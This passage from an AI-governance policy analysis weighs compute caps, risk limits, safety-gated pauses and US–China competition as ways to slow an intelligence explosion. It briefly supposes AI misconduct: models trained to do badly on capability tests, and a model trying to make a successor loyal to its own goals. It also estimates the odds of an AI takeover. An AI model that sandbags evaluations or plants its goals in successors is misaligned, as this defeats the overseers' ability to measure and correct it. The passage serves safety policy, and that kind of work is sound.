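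A fixed share also allows more computation as the company buys chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Reducing that share to 10% is a 6.4-fold cut, which slows software progress threefold at λ = 0.6. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, its capability research is back to its original operations per second after 16 months (own arithmetic). A cap fixed in FLOP/s would not loosen as the company grows. The percentage rule is easier to justify to companies because it doesn't stop them from growing, but a regulator would have to keep lowering the share to maintain the same slowdown.

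Larsen and Dean propose a 15% limit on capability research from January 2027. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the limit would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable.

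The requirement to publish is meant to discourage companies from doing capability research under the safety heading. Most research probably advances both safety and capability, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose dominates. If a company has to publish its results and code, its competitors share the benefit of any capability research it funds this way. But companies might then avoid using their best methods in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share to 25% only if the research turned out to be useful for safety.

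Regulators would adjust the shares according to how fast capabilities were rising, perhaps measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks and having other AI systems review the company's work.

### Slowing down according to risk

The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, so it would prefer a limit on risk to a limit on compute if governments could run the risk limit well. Independent assessors would estimate how much existential risk each company was creating, and the company would have to keep that risk below a maximum.

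The Project supposes that a takeoff at full speed would last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Risk limits might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that averages roughly 1% per company per month, which the Project concedes is enormously high compared with the risks aviation regulators allow. The permitted monthly risk also has to fall if the takeoff gets longer. At exactly 1% for each of three companies, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months and 60% after 30 months (own arithmetic).

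A limit on risk can change what companies do as well as how fast they do it. If a company catches its model trying to make a successor loyal to the model's own goals, slowing research by a factor of four leaves that model in use, whereas a risk limit would give the company a reason to withdraw it. The company would also have a reason to choose less efficient designs that people can monitor, or to use compute to supervise its automated researchers. If the company could show that faster progress was safe, the limit would allow it.

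All of this depends on the assessors, who have no established method for estimating the risk from a system that doesn't exist yet. Companies would also press assessors to find their systems safe. A government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute limit that applies equally to everyone. Monthly assessments might reward quick fixes over research that takes years, and might leave out harm that spreads beyond the company, for instance if a rival steals the model. The Project presents risk limits as the best option in principle, but for these reasons it would begin with simpler rules.

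A less demanding version would stop progress at a set level until a safety condition is met. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass common limits until researchers' ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The limits might depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki gave no initial level or starting date. All the added time would come at one level of capability, and its length would depend on how fast safety research goes. A developer that kept buying chips during the stop would also progress faster after the stop than before it.

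A regulator limited to a rate cap could imitate these schemes by tightening the cap as capability rises. In the thousandfold example, a tenfold cap that begins after the first tenfold gain adds about a year. A regulator that waited until the start of the last tenfold gain could get the same total delay with a 30-fold cap (own arithmetic). That gain would then take 14 months instead of 54 days. But the regulator would have to recognise within weeks that the last gain had begun, because an uncapped developer would complete it so quickly.

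### Rivals outside the cap

A cap in one country also gives other countries time to catch up, which limits how long the government can keep the cap in place. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. On this view, domestic rules can gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

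ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. They can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have shown to work, and learn from leaks and published research. If the leaders slow down, their followers have less to learn from, so the United States would lose part of its lead under compute limits but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability also takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than that share suggests.

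Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the important advantage is in chips, where he puts the American lead at about nine to one. As AI takes over research, more chips mean more researchers and more experiments, so the lead matters more. He considers several ways this advantage could fail. For example, China could pool its compute while American companies stay divided, or export controls on chips could fail.

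If the nine-to-one ratio is taken at face value, a tenfold cap would slightly more than cancel it. Suppose both countries have fully automated AI research, with the same λ and β as in the thousandfold example. The leader's software is 1.9 times as efficient as the rival's, equal to seven months of progress at a tripling each year. A tenfold cap on the leader alone would leave both countries' software improving at almost the same rate, since the leader's better software makes up for its slightly smaller number of operations. Under a hundredfold cap, the rival would catch up in four to five months (own arithmetic). The calculation leaves out copying, which would help the rival close the gap, though the rival would slow down as less remained to copy.

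Chips that the leader isn't allowed to use for research are still a reserve. If a rival came close, the government could protect the lead by lifting the cap and restoring the leader's full compute advantage, as the AI Futures Project suggests it should. But because chips would have accumulated under the cap, lifting it would suddenly accelerate AI progress at a moment of international tension, when companies would have little time for safety tests.

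Security also matters, because a rival that can steal the leader's best model will have it almost as soon as the leader does, even if the leader races ahead. The Project argues that slowing capability research while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels. IFP would extend the lead directly, to give the government more time to manage automated research. It would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and act against the copying of American models.
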